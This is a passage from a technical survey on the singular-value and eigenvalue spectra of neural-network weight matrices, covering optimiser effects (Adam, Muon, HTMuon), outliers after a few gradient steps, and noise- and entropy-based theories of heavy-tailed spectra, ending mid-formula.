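One training step replaces W with W − ηO, where η is the learning rate and O is the update. If the step is small, the i-th singular value of W changes by −η uᵢᵀOvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are its singular vectors. The rest of the update only rotates the singular vectors. In a 768 × 768 matrix, a random update would put 1/768 of its squared Frobenius norm into the part that changes singular values. Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) found in *Spectrally Targeted Muon* that every optimiser they tried puts a larger share into that part than a random update would, but that most of each update is still rotation.

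Plain gradient descent sets O equal to the gradient, so it moves furthest along the gradient's largest singular directions. The gradient's singular values are very uneven. In Goyal and Ramkumar's language model, which has a hidden dimension of 768, the gradient matrices had an effective rank below about 280 for most of training. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to one, and it equals the full dimension when all the singular values are the same. Large steps along a few directions produce outliers.

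*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* describes Adam as keeping running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, so each weight gets a step of roughly the same size. Without the averaging, it would use only the sign of each gradient entry. Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, takes the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the momentum matrix and uses O = UVᵀ, so every singular direction gets a step of the same size.

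A 2 × 2 example shows the difference. Take two gradients, both with singular values 10 and 1:

| Gradient | Gradient descent: singular values of the update | Signs only (simplified Adam) | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| [10, 0; 0, 1] | 10 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| [5.5, 4.5; 4.5, 5.5] | 10 and 1 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Adam equalises the directions when they line up with individual weights, but it can wipe out the weaker one when they don't. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for a one-layer model that stores facts. Depending on how the model represents the facts, the smallest singular value of the simplified Adam update can be less than a quarter of the largest, while those of the Muon update are nearly equal for any orthonormal representation.

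The theoretical temperature of SGD also has no simple counterpart for Muon. An SGD step shrinks as the gradient shrinks, but a Muon step shrinks only when the learning rate does.

### Spectra under Adam and Muon

In language models, at least, the trained weights behave as the update rules suggest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter transformer from ten random starts with each of Muon and Adam. Muon's spectra were flatter than Adam's throughout training and hardly varied between starts, while Adam's varied a lot. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) reports that Muon kept the singular values of the query, key and value matrices in a half-billion-parameter LLaMA model within a controlled range, while AdamW, the version of Adam with separate weight decay, did not.

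The optimizer's effect on the spectrum may depend on the task. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, a paper written almost entirely by an AI system, Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) compare the stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, under AdamW and Muon. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, the stable rank collapsed under AdamW but not under Muon, which also reached a lower loss. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it did not collapse under AdamW, which performed better than Muon.

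Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HTMuon* that Muon's flat spectrum holds language models back. They start from Martin and Mahoney's account, in which good models have heavy-tailed weights, and argue that Muon gives too much influence to small, noisy directions. Their optimiser uses the update UΣᵖVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the momentum. Setting p = 0 gives Muon and p = 1 gives SGD with momentum; they mostly use p = 1/8. If the k-th singular value of the momentum falls as k^(−s), the squared singular values of the update have the tail exponent α = 1 + 1/(2sp). For s = 1, α is 1.5 for SGD with momentum, 5 for HTMuon with p = 1/8, and infinite for Muon.

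HTMuon did lower the fitted α of the weights in most layers. It also improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| LLaMA model size | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| 135 million | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| 350 million | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| 1 billion (HTMuon on every fifth step) | 15.11 | 14.33 | 14.17 |

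HTMuon's gain over Muon nearly disappears at 350 million parameters. Even where the gain is clear, the heavier tail in the weights may not be its cause, since HTMuon changes every update and not just the final spectrum.

Goyal and Ramkumar tested the noise argument more directly. In a 12-layer language model, they equalised only some of the momentum's singular values and left the rest at their original size, far below one. Equalising all but the few largest gave a validation loss of 3.309, close to Muon's 3.280. Equalising only the largest gave losses between 3.43 and 3.88, worse than the 3.396 of AdamW with learning-rate warm-up. The directions with small singular values therefore carry useful signal. This conflicts more with HTMuon's rationale than with its results, because at p = 1/8 a direction with a thousandth of the largest singular value still gets 42% of the largest step, compared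 with 0.1% under SGD.

They also found that AdamW trained well even though it greatly reduced the effective rank of the weights. Some of their modified optimisers kept the rank as high as Muon's but had a clearly worse loss. They conclude that a flat weight spectrum is easy to maintain and is not what lowers the loss.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Allocation*, took the opposite approach to HTMuon and made the update less top-heavy than Muon's. At checkpoints during training, they measured which step size along each singular direction of the momentum reduced the loss most on fresh data. The best step was small for the top direction and several times larger for most of the others, so they kept Muon's step for the top direction and enlarged the rest. In models of 124 million to 1 billion parameters, this reached Muon's final loss with 13–24% fewer training tokens.

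One optimiser makes the updates more top-heavy and the other makes them less so, yet both beat Muon. The quality of a language model therefore can't be judged from the heaviness of its spectrum without knowing which optimiser trained it. All of these models are small, with at most a billion parameters.

### Weight decay and low rank

With weight decay of strength λ, each step replaces W with W − ηλW − ηO. After t steps, a fraction of about e^(−ηλt) of the initial weights remains. The random bulk they contributed to the spectrum also fades, unless noise in the updates replaces it.

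This may explain part of the batch-size table. Hodgkinson and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9, which in the usual implementation makes the effective learning rate ten times larger. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so at batch size 1000 the full 200 epochs take 10,000 steps, and decay shrinks the initial weights by about 2%. At batch size 5, a single epoch takes 10,000 steps, and decay shrinks the initial weights to about 2% of their original size. At batch size 100, where the bulk first loses its Marchenko–Pastur shape, 200 epochs would leave them at about 14%, and early stopping would leave them larger. Repeating the experiment without weight decay would show how much of the change comes from noise.

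Whether a matrix becomes low-rank depends on the minimum that training approaches and on the network having more than one layer, not just on the initial weights fading. Suppose a linear network is trained to reproduce a matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, and the objective is half the squared error plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, with λ = 0.5.

With one layer, each singular value y shrinks to y/(1 + λ), which gives 2, 0.67 and 0.13, and the rank stays at three. With two layers, the penalty for producing a singular value p in the product is smallest when each layer supplies √p, and it then equals λp. The best p is y − λ, or zero if y is smaller than λ. The product has singular values 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so weight decay has removed the weakest direction. Each layer's weight spectrum has the same three values, apart from the factor 1/N. Networks with a quadratic activation behave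 similarly, and theorists can calculate their whole spectrum.

The calculation assumes that training reaches the minimum of the penalised objective. AdamW settles at a different point because it applies decay outside its rescaling of the gradient. With Muon, decay caps the singular values of W instead of removing weak directions. Muon's update has a largest singular value of 1, so once the singular values of W are below 1/λ, they cannot exceed it. Some versions multiply the update by a fixed factor, which scales the limit equally.

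A short run may also end before weight decay has much effect. When Goyal and Ramkumar switched off weight decay in AdamW, the loss after 1,530 steps was 3.397 instead of 3.396. They attribute AdamW's low rank to its updates, which keep adding to W's largest singular directions.

### Matching a theory to a recipe

The training recipe and the measured shape of the spectrum together narrow down which kind of theory is worth trying. The last column gives a sign that the theory was the wrong choice.

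| Recipe | Typical shape | Kind of theory that could apply | Sign that it does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate, wide layer, little decay | Marchenko–Pastur, unchanged | The random-matrix law of the initial weights | Eigenvalues clearly outside the edge |
| A few large gradient steps | Random bulk and a few outliers | A low-rank signal added to the initial weights | The bulk itself has changed shape |
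| Long, noisy training with small batches | Heavier-tailed bulk | A distribution of weights set by the training noise | The shape depends on when training stopped |
| Training to convergence with a squared-weight penalty | Many eigenvalues at or near zero | The minimum of a regularised objective or free energy | Much of the initial random bulk is still there |
| Adam or Muon | Often heavy-tailed or low-rank for Adam, flatter for Muon | A theory built on that optimiser's own update | The theory assumes steps proportional to the gradient |

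## The first outliers: predicting the spectrum after a few gradient steps

A few large gradient steps can push one or more eigenvalues out of the random bulk while leaving the bulk itself unchanged. Theorists can predict this case almost completely because the first step starts from random weights.

### Why the first step is nearly rank one

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, study a two-layer network with d inputs and h hidden units:

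f(x) = (1/√h) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

The weight vectors wᵢ are the rows of W, whose entries start as independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. The readout weights aᵢ have variance 1/h and stay fixed while W takes one step of gradient descent on n examples with Gaussian inputs. The numbers n, d and h grow together at fixed ratios.

If the loss is half the mean squared error, the gradient for hidden unit i is

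−(1/n) Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ)) (aᵢ/√h) σ′(wᵢ·x_μ) x_μ

where μ runs over the examples. At the start the output f is only of order 1/√h, so the error y − f is almost equal to the label y. Next, split the activation into a linear part and a remainder, σ(z) = μ₁z + σ⊥(z), where μ₁ is the average of zσ(z) over a standard Gaussian z. Its derivative is then the constant μ₁ plus a term σ⊥′ that averages to zero. Keeping only the constant gives

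gradient for unit i ≈ −(μ₁/√h) aᵢ β̂, with β̂ = (1/n) Σ_μ y_μ x_μ

Every row is a multiple of the same vector β̂, so the matrix has rank one. The neglected term takes different signs for different units and examples, so it does not build up in any one direction. Ba and colleagues prove that its largest singular value is at most of order (log n)²/√n times the gradient's.

The vector β̂ is the correlation between inputs and labels. For Gaussian inputs, it estimates the linear part of the teacher, μ\*β, where β is a unit vector and μ\* is the size of the linear part. With n examples in d dimensions, the estimate also contains sampling noise of squared length E[y²]d/n, where E[y²] is the mean squared label.

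Neither a nor β̂ depends on the initial W, so the first step satisfies the BBP formula's condition that signal and noise be independent. If the step is η√h times the gradient, the signal strength is

θ = ημ₁ √(μ\*² + E[y²]d/n)

and an outlier appears when θ exceeds (h/d)^(1/4). As an example, take a tanh network with as many hidden units as inputs, four examples per input dimension and a noiseless linear teacher y = β·x. Then μ₁ is 0.606 and θ is 0.677η, so the threshold is η = 1.48. The bulk of the squared singular values of W ends at 4, before and after the step.

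| Learning rate η | Largest squared singular value | Squared overlap with β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 (the edge) | 0 |
| 2 | 4.38 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 6.37 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 18.57 | 0.75 |

The overlap in this example cannot exceed 0.8 at any step size, because a fifth of the squared length of β̂ is sampling noise.

Because of that noise, an outlier can also appear when the network has learned nothing. If the teacher has no linear part, μ\* is zero but θ is not, and a large enough step still produces an outlier. Its singular vector is a direction in which the inputs and labels happened to correlate in this training set.

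### How large the step has to be

The result depends on how η scales with the width, so suppose η grows as h^p:

| Step size | Weight spectrum after one step |
|---|---|
| η shrinks as the network widens (p < 0) | No visible change |
| η fixed (p = 0), θ below the threshold | No visible change |
| η fixed, θ above the threshold | One outlier, bulk unchanged |
| 0 < p < 1/2 | One outlier, whose singular value grows as h^p |
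| p = 1/2 | A huge outlier; the neglected part of the gradient now affects the bulk too |

At p = 1/2 a typical weight changes by about as much as its initial size. Beyond that, the update swamps the initial weights.

Ba and colleagues also retrained the readout on new data after the step to measure how much the step helped. With fixed η, the new features are better than random ones but still cannot beat the best linear model of the input. With p = 1/2, they can beat it for some teachers. A network can therefore have a visible outlier even if it has learned only a linear function.

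Between these two cases, more spikes appear in the feature matrix, which contains the output of every hidden unit on every example. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows that with fixed η this matrix has one spike, which carries only the linear part of the target. If η grows as h^p, further spikes appear, one for each polynomial degree. The step shifts the input of unit i by an amount proportional to ηaᵢ(β̂·x), and expanding the activation in this shift gives a term of degree k whose size relative to the random bulk is h^(kp − (k−1)/2). This term stays visible if p is at least (k − 1)/(2k), so the quadratic term emerges at p = 1/4 and the cubic term at p = 1/3. The weight matrix still has a single outlier, so we cannot tell from its spectrum which of these terms the network has learned.

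### A second step

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, extend the calculation to two steps, with learning rates h^p₁ and h^p₂. The second gradient is no longer close to rank one. After the first step, the factor σ′(wᵢ·x) depends on aᵢ(β̂·x), and expanding it gives a separate rank-one matrix for each power k. Its direction in input space is

(1/n) Σ_μ y_μ (β̂·x_μ)^k x_μ

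and its size in the updated weights is h^(p₂ − k(1/2 − p₁)). The second step can therefore add as many new outliers as there are whole numbers k up to p₂/(1/2 − p₁). If p₁ + p₂ is below 1/2, there are none, and two steps on the same data do the same as one step with the summed learning rate.

They checked this in a simulation with 20,000 hidden units, 14,000 inputs, 40,000 examples, p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.4. The formula allows two new directions, but the coefficient for k = 1 is zero because tanh is an odd function. That leaves one new outlier besides the original one, which matches the simulation.

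The teacher in the simulation was the cubic z³ − 3z, whose linear Hermite coefficient is zero, so the first outlier was unrelated to the teacher's direction. The second did align with it, but only if both steps used the same batch. A vector β̂ fitted to a set of labels depends on each of them, so β̂·x_μ includes a multiple of y_μ. The term with k = 2 then contains y³, which correlates with the teacher's direction even though y does not. With a fresh batch, the alignment vanishes because the first-step predictions do not depend on the new labels.

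This matters because one step needs many examples to learn such targets. According to Moniri and Hassani, Yatin Dandi and colleagues showed that one step with n proportional to d can learn only a single direction, and that a target whose lowest polynomial component has degree κ needs on the order of d^κ examples. For the cubic teacher, one step therefore needs on the order of d³ examples, while two steps on a reused batch need a multiple of d.

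### From outliers to a heavy tail without noise

Many explanations of heavy-tailed weights start from the randomness of SGD. In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed that randomness by computing every gradient on the full dataset. Their tanh network had 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden units, and it learned from 2,000 examples labelled by a noisy softplus teacher that depends on one direction of the input. They trained only the first layer, then refitted the readout on new data.

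With plain gradient descent, a single step at η = 0.1 changed nothing and a step at η = 2000 produced an outlier. These numbers differ from those above because the update has no extra factor √h and the weights start with variance 1. The formula of Ba and colleagues puts the threshold a little above 2000 if one ignores the untrained network's output, which is not quite negligible with this initialisation. Among the learning rates tried, the test loss also began to fall at 2000.

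Adam needs a far smaller learning rate, because its first step uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If the signs form a rank-one pattern of +1 and −1, the update has a singular value of √(hd) times the step size, where √(hd) is 1,225 in this case. Kothapalli and colleagues prove that a learning rate proportional to 1/√h is enough for the update to match the largest singular value of the initial weights. With Adam's usual constants and their version of the update, which omits the standard correction for early steps, the BBP threshold is a learning rate of about 0.009. This is probably an underestimate, since the neglected part of the gradient flips some signs. In the experiment, generalisation started to improve at 0.01.

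Continued training with the larger rates turned the outlier into a heavy tail. With Adam at η = 0.2, an outlier stood apart after one step, the bulk began to decay at step 5, and a heavy tail set in around step 50. The time it took depended strongly on the learning rate:

| Adam learning rate | Heavy tail visible after |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 10,000 steps, but not 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 steps, but not 10,000 |

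Kothapalli and colleagues attribute the difference to the gap between the outlier and the bulk after the first step. They say the tail forms as the outlier diffuses into the bulk, but they prove only the one-step result.

Low-rank updates cannot explain the tail, because ten rank-one steps can push at most ten eigenvalues above the bulk, whereas the whole distribution of 1,000 eigenvalues changed. The tail must therefore come from the remainder, the part of the updates that the one-step theory discards. Adam amplifies the remainder along with the signal, because an entry whose sign the remainder has flipped still moves by a full step. This amplification is a likely cause of the tail under Adam.

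In a further experiment with 8,000 examples and ten steps, the fitted tail exponent was between 2 and 2.5 for Adam learning rates from 0.01 to 1, and within that range heavier tails accompanied lower test loss. At learning rates above 100, the exponent dropped below 1.8 and the network did worse. The test set had only 200 examples, and a fitted exponent does not establish a power law. Still, the experiment shows that such a tail can form without gradient noise. VGG11 and ResNet18, two image networks, also developed heavy tails in some layers after ten full-batch Adam steps.

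*Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics* (2026) proposes that the number of steps τ between the first outlier and the heavy tail follows the law τ ≈ CΔ^(−γ)d^ρ, where Δ is the gap between outlier and bulk and C, γ and ρ are constants. Runs that stop before a tail appears are included as lower bounds on τ. The final exponent is a poor substitute for τ, since a run that reaches a heavy tail at step 5 can end with nearly the same exponent as one that reaches it at step 190.

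### A linear model in which the outlier leaves during training

In all of these theories the outlier appears because the signal grows while the bulk stays still. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solve a model in which the bulk shrinks as well. The student is a single matrix W that maps an input x to Wx, and the teacher is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ with unit vectors u and v. The inputs are Gaussian and the supply of data is unlimited. Each full-batch step then moves W a fraction η of the way to the teacher, so that after t steps

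W_t = qW₀ + (1 − q)uvᵀ, with q = (1 − η)^t

Training adds no noise here. The bulk keeps its Marchenko–Pastur shape, but its variance falls as q²σ², where σ²/d is the variance of the initial entries. The signal grows as 1 − q. With r the ratio of outputs to inputs, the BBP threshold is the point where 1 − q equals r^(1/4)qσ. Solving for t gives

t_c = −ln(1 + r^(1/4)σ) / ln(1 − η)

For r = 0.5 and σ = 1, t_c is 2.1 steps at η = 0.25, 5.8 at η = 0.1 and 60.7 at η = 0.01. A single step is enough if η exceeds 0.46. At η = 0.1, the formulas give this history, with eigenvalues of WWᵀ:

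| Step | Edge of the bulk | Largest eigenvalue | Squared overlap with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.016 | 1.016 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.823 | 0.825 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.624 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.794 | 0.99 |

The largest eigenvalue falls until about step 10, while the network is learning fastest, and then climbs towards its final value of 1. The outlier becomes visible because the bulk moves away from it.

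For η between 1 and 2, the weights overshoot the teacher at every step but still converge, and above 2 they diverge. Park and colleagues call the range between the one-step threshold and η = 1 favourable. This range narrows as the initial weights get larger.

The bulk shrinks this way because unlimited data determine every entry of W. With a finite dataset, each step multiplies the old weights by I − ηĈ, where Ĉ is the measured covariance of the inputs. Different directions then shrink at different rates, and the bulk loses its Marchenko–Pastur shape. With fewer examples than input dimensions, some directions don't shrink at all. In simulations with one example per input dimension, the outlier appeared only for a limited range of η and rejoined the bulk at larger values. With ten examples per dimension, the results were close to the unlimited-data formulas. Small batches also add noise to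 the bulk at every step.

Nonlinear activations mainly rescale the two competing terms. With ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs, the old weights decay half as fast and the pull towards the teacher is a quarter as strong. In the example, this raises the one-step threshold from 0.46 to 1.25. Park and colleagues derive this for the first step only, but in simulations the boundaries still separated good from bad learning rates after 75 steps.

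They also trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to predict age from photographs of faces, using many combinations of learning rate and initial variance. This task has no known teacher, so they compared the leading singular vectors from different random starts. When the network predicted age well, the runs shared a group of leading directions. When the learning rate was too small, the overlap was no greater than chance. At large learning rates the runs shared the top direction, but the leading directions were mostly principal components of the photographs, the directions in which the images vary most. An outlier that reappears in every run can therefore reflect the inputs rather than the task.

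### Testing the low-rank picture on a real layer

The exact formulas depend on Gaussian inputs and, except for the linear model, cover only a few steps with a fixed readout. Some of the predicted behavior also occurs in longer training. Wang and colleagues saw an outlier appear above a threshold learning rate in a network trained well past the first step. But the BBP formula's independence condition becomes harder to justify with each step.

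Training the readout as well creates another difficulty. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) points out that in a two-layer linear network with weight matrices A and B, replacing A by SA and B by BS⁻¹ leaves the product BA unchanged for any invertible matrix S. The predictions and loss stay the same, but the spectra of A and B can be very different, so a theory that reproduces the loss curve exactly may still get the weight spectra wrong.

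A direct test of the one-step theory is to compute the singular values of W − W₀, the trained weights minus the initial weights, as Thamm and colleagues did. If the theory holds, one singular value is far larger than the rest. In the tanh example above, the rank-one part accounts for about 95% of the squared size of the first update, and the rest is spread thinly over many directions. Inserting the large singular values into the BBP formula should then reproduce the outliers of W. If the spectrum of W − W₀ is instead about as broad as that of W₀, the low-rank theory does not apply to that layer.

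Subtracting W₀ from W_t can mislead when the initial weights have shrunk, whether through learning, as in the linear model, or through weight decay. In the linear model, W_t − W₀ equals −(1 − q)(W₀ − uvᵀ), which has full rank. For r = 0.5 and σ = 1, the largest eigenvalue of this difference is only 3% above the edge of its bulk at every step, even when W_t has a clear outlier. The remedy is to estimate the fraction of W₀ that survives and subtract only that multiple of W₀. The estimate is the sum of the products of matching entries of W_t and W₀, divided by the sum of the squared entries of W₀. In the linear model, this leaves almost exactly the rank-one signal.

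## Spectra from training noise and entropy

Theories built on a few large gradient steps keep the random bulk of the initial weight spectrum and add outliers to it. Long, noisy training can erase that bulk, so a theory of the final spectrum has to describe all the eigenvalues together. Two groups of theorists derive the same formula for this, one from the noise in SGD's updates and the other from an entropy argument about which matrices a trained network is likely to contain.

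### Eigenvalues that repel one another

The formula is the joint density of the M eigenvalues of X, which gives the relative probability of finding them all at particular positions:

P(x₁, …, x_M) ∝ ∏_{i<j} |xᵢ − xⱼ|^β × exp(−Σᵢ V(xᵢ))

An eigenvalue on its own would most likely lie where the potential V is lowest. The product over pairs is zero whenever two eigenvalues coincide, so the eigenvalues repel one another, more strongly for larger β. With β = 0 they would be independent draws from a density proportional to exp(−V). Physicists call this model a Coulomb gas because it also describes electric charges that repel one another on a line.

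The eigenvalues repel because the eigenvectors are free to rotate. A symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries a and d and off-diagonal entry b has eigenvalues separated by √((a − d)² + 4b²). This gap is small only if a − d and b are both small, so the probability density of a small gap is proportional to its size, and β is 1. If b is always zero, the eigenvectors cannot rotate and the gap closes whenever a = d, so β is 0.

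A layer with Gaussian random weights has β = 1 and V(x) = Nx/(2σ²) − ((N − M − 1)/2) ln x. For large M, this potential and the repulsion between eigenvalues balance at the Marchenko–Pastur law. Training can change the spectrum by changing V or β. In the noise theories, β stays at 1 and V comes from the loss and the noise. In the entropy theory, V comes from how well the network's features fit the labels, and β is nearly zero.

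### From SGD to the Dyson equation

Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, model SGD on one weight matrix as a random process. Each step uses the gradient averaged over B examples, which by the central limit theorem is roughly the true gradient plus Gaussian noise that shrinks as 1/√B. With learning rate η, each step therefore adds a random change to each weight, with size proportional to η/√B.

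The step adds a small symmetric matrix E to X. In the basis where X is diagonal, perturbation theory gives the change in the i-th eigenvalue:

Δxᵢ = Eᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} Eᵢⱼ² / (xᵢ − xⱼ)

The diagonal entry Eᵢᵢ contains the systematic pull of the gradient, Kᵢ, and a random kick. The sum pushes xᵢ up from the eigenvalues below it and down from those above it. Random off-diagonal noise therefore drives eigenvalues apart on average, even though the noise itself has no preferred sign. If Eᵢⱼ² averages g² and the diagonal noise has variance 2g², the result is the Dyson equation, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson:

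xᵢ → xᵢ + Kᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} g²/(xᵢ − xⱼ) + √2 g ξᵢ

where ξᵢ is a standard Gaussian random number. If the pull Kᵢ is the downhill slope of a potential U(xᵢ), the process settles into the joint density above with β = 1 and V = U/g². The pull is proportional to η and g² to η²/B, so V is proportional to B/η. Doubling the learning rate and the batch size together should therefore leave the final spectrum unchanged, a pattern that practitioners had already noticed and named the linear scaling rule.

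The simplest case can be solved exactly for a large layer. Suppose a single matrix W is trained to reproduce a teacher matrix W\* from uncorrelated inputs, and every weight receives independent noise of the same strength s. Each weight then fluctuates around its target with variance ηs²/((2 − η)B). The trained matrix is W\* plus a Gaussian random matrix, so a low-rank teacher gives a Marchenko–Pastur bulk and possibly some outliers. With η = 0.1, B = 10 and s = 1, the variance is 0.0053, and the bulk of a 2000 × 1000 layer ends at 0.015. The initial weights do not affect this spectrum, but it is again a random bulk with outliers. Uniform noise cannot create a heavy tail here, so the tail would have to come from the teacher or from non-uniform noise.

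### Tests on small models

Aarts and colleagues tested the theory on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a model with one visible and one hidden layer that learns a probability distribution from samples. Their machine had ten units in each layer and Gaussian variables, so they could calculate the pull on each eigenvalue. The distribution it had to learn fixed ten target eigenvalues, two single and the rest in four equal pairs. They trained 7,500 machines for each setting, with learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 4 to 64.

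The machines never learned two equal eigenvalues. When rescaled by the average gap, the gaps within all four pairs followed Wigner's formula, which has no free parameters. The spread of the eigenvalues around their targets grew as √(η/B). The theory also gave the relative spread of the different pairs, so only one overall constant had to be fitted. Repulsion between eigenvalues also shifted them away from their targets, and this shift vanished only as η/B went to zero.

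In the second test, a 2 × 2 student learned a 2 × 2 teacher with two equal eigenvalues. Theory predicts an average gap of √(πηA/B) between the student's eigenvalues, where A is the strength of the noise. The fitted coefficient was 1.87, 6% above the predicted √π = 1.77, possibly because the theory ignores finite step sizes. But Aarts and colleagues had to add the noise by hand, because the gradient noise in this model vanishes as the student approaches the teacher and ordinary SGD would not have produced a visible gap.

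Both tests involve at most ten eigenvalues. Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, studied a transformer with 210,000 weights, trained with AdamW. Its attention key matrices were 64 × 16. The gaps between eigenvalues followed Wigner's formula from initialisation through 5,000 training steps, but the theory could not predict the histogram of eigenvalues because nobody knows the potential for such a network. They instead fitted a Marchenko–Pastur law with adjustable area and variance. The fitted variance rose from 1/3 to nearly 1 in some layers, and by the end 15–25% of the spectrum lay in a tail that the fit did not describe.

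The gaps are a weak test of the noise theory because Wigner's formula also holds for an untrained layer and for most random matrices with β = 1. The theory's distinctive predictions are the positions and widths, and the evidence for those comes from the small models.

### A gamma density for the tail

In *From SGD to Spectra*, Olsen and colleagues also assume uniform noise, with a diffusion constant D, and their equation for the singular values has the same three parts as the Dyson equation. To obtain a stationary density, they replace the repulsion and the loss with a single average force that pulls each squared singular value λ back towards a typical size. For a layer with N rows and M columns, this gives a gamma distribution:

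p(λ) ∝ λ^((N−M+3)/4 − 1) e^(−kλ)

where k is the restoring force divided by 4ηD. Olsen and colleagues describe the tail as a power law, but the exponential factor makes it fall much faster than one.

Ignoring the repulsion between eigenvalues causes a larger error. For a 2000 × 1000 layer, the formula gives a spread of only 6% around the average eigenvalue, whereas the Marchenko–Pastur law gives 71%. Most of the width of a random bulk comes from the repulsion, so the gamma density cannot describe the bulk of such a layer. Olsen and colleagues use the gamma density only for the eigenvalues beyond the random edge.

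The singular-value equation also contains an error. For a matrix with a single column of N weights, noise alone must increase the column's squared length by 2ηDN per unit of time, but the equation gives ηD(N + 2). For wider matrices, the equation makes the repulsion between singular values half as strong as it should be. The error should matter little for the largest singular values if the gradient dominates their motion.

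The experiments used SGD on a small GPT-2 model, a vision transformer and a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. For one layer of the fully connected network, trained on CIFAR-10, the equation closely tracked the eight largest singular values until about batch 300 of 800, when a tail began to form. The forecast uses the gradient throughout training, so this agreement mainly confirms the gradient term. The gamma density reproduced the general shape of the tail but predicted far too few eigenvalues in it.

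The theory also takes its constants from the network during or after training. Olsen and colleagues estimate D from the gap between the largest and the median singular value, which is a property of the spectrum they want to predict. They set the restoring force from the measured variance of the batch gradients. In the vision transformer, the gap between singular values grew with the learning rate in all layers, but about five times as fast in one feed-forward matrix as in the output layer. A single noise constant for the whole network would not capture this difference.

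### When the noise is not uniform

Backpropagation gives a direct reason to doubt that training noise is roughly equal in all directions, as the theories of Aarts and Olsen assume. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is the outer product of the layer's input and the error signal from the layers above, so it has rank one. The gradient noise from a batch of 10 independent examples, measured against the full-dataset gradient, is therefore dominated by at most 10 directions, even in a layer with 1,000 directions. These directions change over many steps, but they stay concentrated where the layer's inputs vary most. If the covariance of those inputs has a power-law spectrum, the accumulated noise can have one too.

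Huang and Deng report that the noise is strongest where the loss is steepest, and that in deep networks it often has occasional large jumps that a Gaussian does not describe. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives the noise exactly for networks without nonlinearities, assuming their layers are balanced and aligned. One part of the noise comes from the mismatch between the network and the data, and another from errors in the labels. Without label errors, the noise vanishes as the network fits the data, and the stationary distribution shrinks to a single point, whereas uniform noise gives a stationary density of finite width.

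The singular values of the difference between a batch gradient and the full gradient show whether the noise is spread over many directions or only a few. Repeating the run with η and B both doubled tests the scaling rule, although the rule can hold even when the noise is far from uniform.

### Multiplicative noise and heavy-tailed weights

Another line of work explains heavy tails by noise that multiplies the weights. Suppose a single weight learns to predict noisy labels from a Gaussian input x of variance 1, with one example per step and learning rate η. Each step multiplies the weight's error by 1 − ηx² and adds a small random term. Most steps shrink the error, but a large x makes it grow, and several large inputs in a row can make it very large. Hodgkinson and colleagues credit Kesten (1973) with the general result that such processes have power-law tails.

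In this example the density of the error falls as a power law with exponent μ + 1, where the average of |1 − ηx²|^μ equals 1. A learning rate η of about 0.38 gives μ = 4, and 2/3 gives μ = 2, where the variance becomes infinite. With batches of 10, the variance becomes infinite only at a learning rate of 1.67.

The result concerns individual weights, which are rarely heavy-tailed in trained networks. Extreme entries produce large eigenvalues, since one entry of size w adds about w²/N by itself, but a spectrum can have a heavy tail without them. For example, multiplying a Gaussian matrix by a diagonal matrix with power-law entries, and then by a random rotation, gives a spectrum with a power-law tail. The rotation mixes so many columns that each entry is close to Gaussian. Prakash and Martin's shuffling test distinguishes heavy tails caused by extreme entries from those that arise without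 them.

Hodgkinson and colleagues conclude that Kesten's mechanism, as studied so far, mainly applies to chaotic training. They leave open whether a matrix version of it could produce heavy-tailed eigenvalues without heavy-tailed weights.

### The entropy argument

Hodgkinson and colleagues assume, without modelling individual training steps, that training minimises the average loss plus a temperature times the relative entropy, which measures how far the trained distribution of weights differs from the initial one. A Gibbs distribution minimises this sum. They apply this assumption separately to the last layer's weights and to the features (the outputs of the last hidden layer), with a temperature for each.

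Let F be the matrix of overlaps between the features of every pair of training examples, up to a scale and a small constant on the diagonal. Its density after training is

q(F) ∝ (det F)^(−a) exp(−b Tr(ΣF⁻¹)) π(F)

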